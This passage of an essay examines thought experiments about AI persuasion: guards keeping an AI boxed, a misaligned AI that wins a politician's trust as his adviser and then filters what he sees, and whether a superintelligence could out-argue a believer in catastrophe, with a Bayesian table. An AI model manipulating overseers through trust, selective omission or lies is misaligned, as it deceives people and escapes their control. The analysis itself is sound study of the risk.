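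Even people who take an idea seriously may imagine the wrong thing. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) discusses zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like us but have no conscious experience. He noticed that philosophers underestimated how much they had to imagine and kept describing zombies that didn't fit this definition, for example by being less likely than us to invent words for their feelings.

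People also imagine persuaders and guards who don't match their stated assumptions. A sceptic stipulates an AI more persuasive than any human, then pictures it opening with "Let me out and I will cure cancer", which even a mediocre salesman would know was a bad start. A believer stipulates a guard who has firmly resolved to refuse, then pictures one who is lonely, bored and already falling in love with the AI. Some guards are lonely, but a thought experiment that relies on this should include it in the list of assumptions.

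### The salesman and the adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI would more likely be the listener's best adviser, whom it is generally in their interest to believe, than the salesman-like persuader people usually imagine. A salesman is a stranger who obviously wants something, so the listener is on guard from the first sentence.

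Its imaginary politician learned this by dismissing the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then spent hours helping to repair the political damage. When it later reports that a longtime human adviser is disloyal, the politician has good reason to listen. A politician who distrusts the AI and double-checks everything will also be slower than rivals who don't.

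A rough calculation shows how much the relationship could matter. Suppose 95 of the AI's last 100 surprising claims turned out to be true. Someone who goes by that record will be about 95% confident in the next surprising claim, however the AI words it. A salesman with no record would need a remarkable speech to inspire the same confidence. The politician is wrong to assume that the new claim is as likely to be true as the earlier ones, because the AI may have told the truth 95 times because it had no reason to lie until now.

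In the comments on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one reader objects that the influence it describes isn't really persuasion. The reader argues that governments already have technical advisers who exaggerate the importance of their own fields, and democracies survive them. The reader accepts that people might defer to a sufficiently competent AI on every question of strategy, but finds it odd to call that AI extremely persuasive when so little depends on its skill at persuading. The author replies that human advisers have rarely been able to influence many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still did most of the important thinking themselves. An AI that summarizes politicians' documents and conversations would also control much of what they see.

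The story does count as persuasion, but the reader is right that a trusted position and a talent for persuading are separate assumptions. When a story includes both, we can't tell which one changed the politician's mind. Varying them one at a time would help. If a fairly ordinary talker in the same position would also have turned the politician against the adviser, the story is a warning about whom politicians trust. It is about superpersuasion if the superintelligence could have done the same thing as a stranger, in one evening.

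The relationship can also work against the persuader. A guard whose job is to distrust the AI is harder to persuade than a stranger, and an adviser caught in one serious lie may never regain trust. According to the post, such a lie is less likely to be exposed than people hope, partly because the AI could choose which corrections the politician sees. This is another assumption about the channel, and it would be false in an office where staff regularly bring the politician news on paper.

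### Out-arguing a believer in doom

*Could a superintelligence out argue a doomer*, a 2023 forum post, presents a dilemma for firm believers in AI catastrophe. If they say a superintelligence could rationally convince them that catastrophe is unlikely, they seem to admit that it is unlikely. If they say it couldn't, they seem to admit that its powers of persuasion are limited, which believers in catastrophe often deny.

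The dilemma fails because a person can be convinced of something false. As one commenter on the post pointed out, a superintelligence could use invalid but extremely convincing arguments. A believer can therefore answer, "Yes, it could convince me, and I would be wrong", without contradiction.

We can get more out of the question by stating its assumptions:

1. **The claim.** If companies build a superintelligence with today's methods, it will kill nearly everyone. The believer puts the probability of this at 90%.
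2. **Abilities.** The AI knows whether the claim is true and explains things better than any human teacher.
3. **Knowledge of the listener.** It has read everything she has published.
4. **Channel.** They exchange text for ten hours over a week, and she can ask questions.
5. **Listener.** She is careful, well informed and willing to change her mind.
6. **Relationship.** They have never spoken before.
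7. **Means.** The AI says only true things, and it must include every fact that matters. It can't pay or threaten her.
8. **Success.** A month later, she puts the probability of catastrophe below 10%.

To judge what we can learn from her change of mind, we need to know how often the AI would convince her if the claim were false and how often if it were true. Suppose the figures are 90% and 1%. Out of 1,000 believers like her, each facing a separate question of the same difficulty, 100 would be wrong, and the AI would convince 90 of them. The other 900 would be right, and it would convince 9 of them. So 90 of the 99 people it convinces (about 91%) were wrong to begin with, and an outsider who hears that she has changed her mind should probably change theirs too.

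Each remaining row changes one assumption of this version, except the row that adds an opponent, which also lets the AI leave things out. All the percentages in the two middle columns are illustrative guesses.

| Version | Convinces her if catastrophe is unlikely | Convinces her if catastrophe is likely | How often it convinces her overall | Chance that catastrophe really is unlikely, once it has |
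|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 90% | 1% | 10% | 91% |
| It gets 500 words and she can't reply | 20% | 0.2% | 2% | 92% |
| It is honest, but wrong one time in five | 72% | 18% | 23% | 31% |
| It may leave out true facts | 95% | 60% | 64% | 15% |
| It may leave out true facts, but an equally able AI argues against it | 90% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| It may lie | 95% | 95% | 95% | 10% |

Narrowing the channel makes the AI succeed much less often but hardly changes what we can infer from a success. If the AI is allowed to lie, it convinces her almost every time, and we learn nothing from her change of mind because it would have happened whether or not the claim was true. The row for the honest but fallible AI may be the most surprising, because that AI never tries to mislead anyone, yet most of the people it convinced would have been right before they listened.

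Whatever percentages we choose, her change of mind can't be good evidence if the AI would convince her nearly every time, because there is a limit on how often anyone can persuade a rational listener. She thinks there is a 10% chance that catastrophe is unlikely, so she can expect a persuader she understands perfectly to raise this to 90% at most one time in nine. The original dilemma is right that if she were certain an honest and well-informed AI would convince her, she ought to agree with it already. But she can consistently believe that an honest AI probably wouldn't convince her and that a dishonest one almost certainly would.

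The thought experiment also needs to specify its setting. One person who replied to the post imagined an AI that has already taken control of the world and tells the believer that if it had wanted to kill everyone, it would have done so last year. This is a good argument that a rational listener might well accept, but it depends on evidence that nobody has before the takeover. The believer could therefore be right to worry now, even if the argument would persuade them after the takeover.

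The rule that the AI must tell the whole truth causes a subtler problem. Much of the believer's fear is that nobody can make a superintelligence do what people want. If she knows that engineers have found a way to enforce this rule, she has strong evidence against her view before the conversation starts, and her probability of catastrophe would already be below 90%. We could instead stipulate that the AI is honest but that she doesn't know it. She would then have good reason to discount what it says, and 90% would be far too high an estimate of how often it convinces her when she is wrong.
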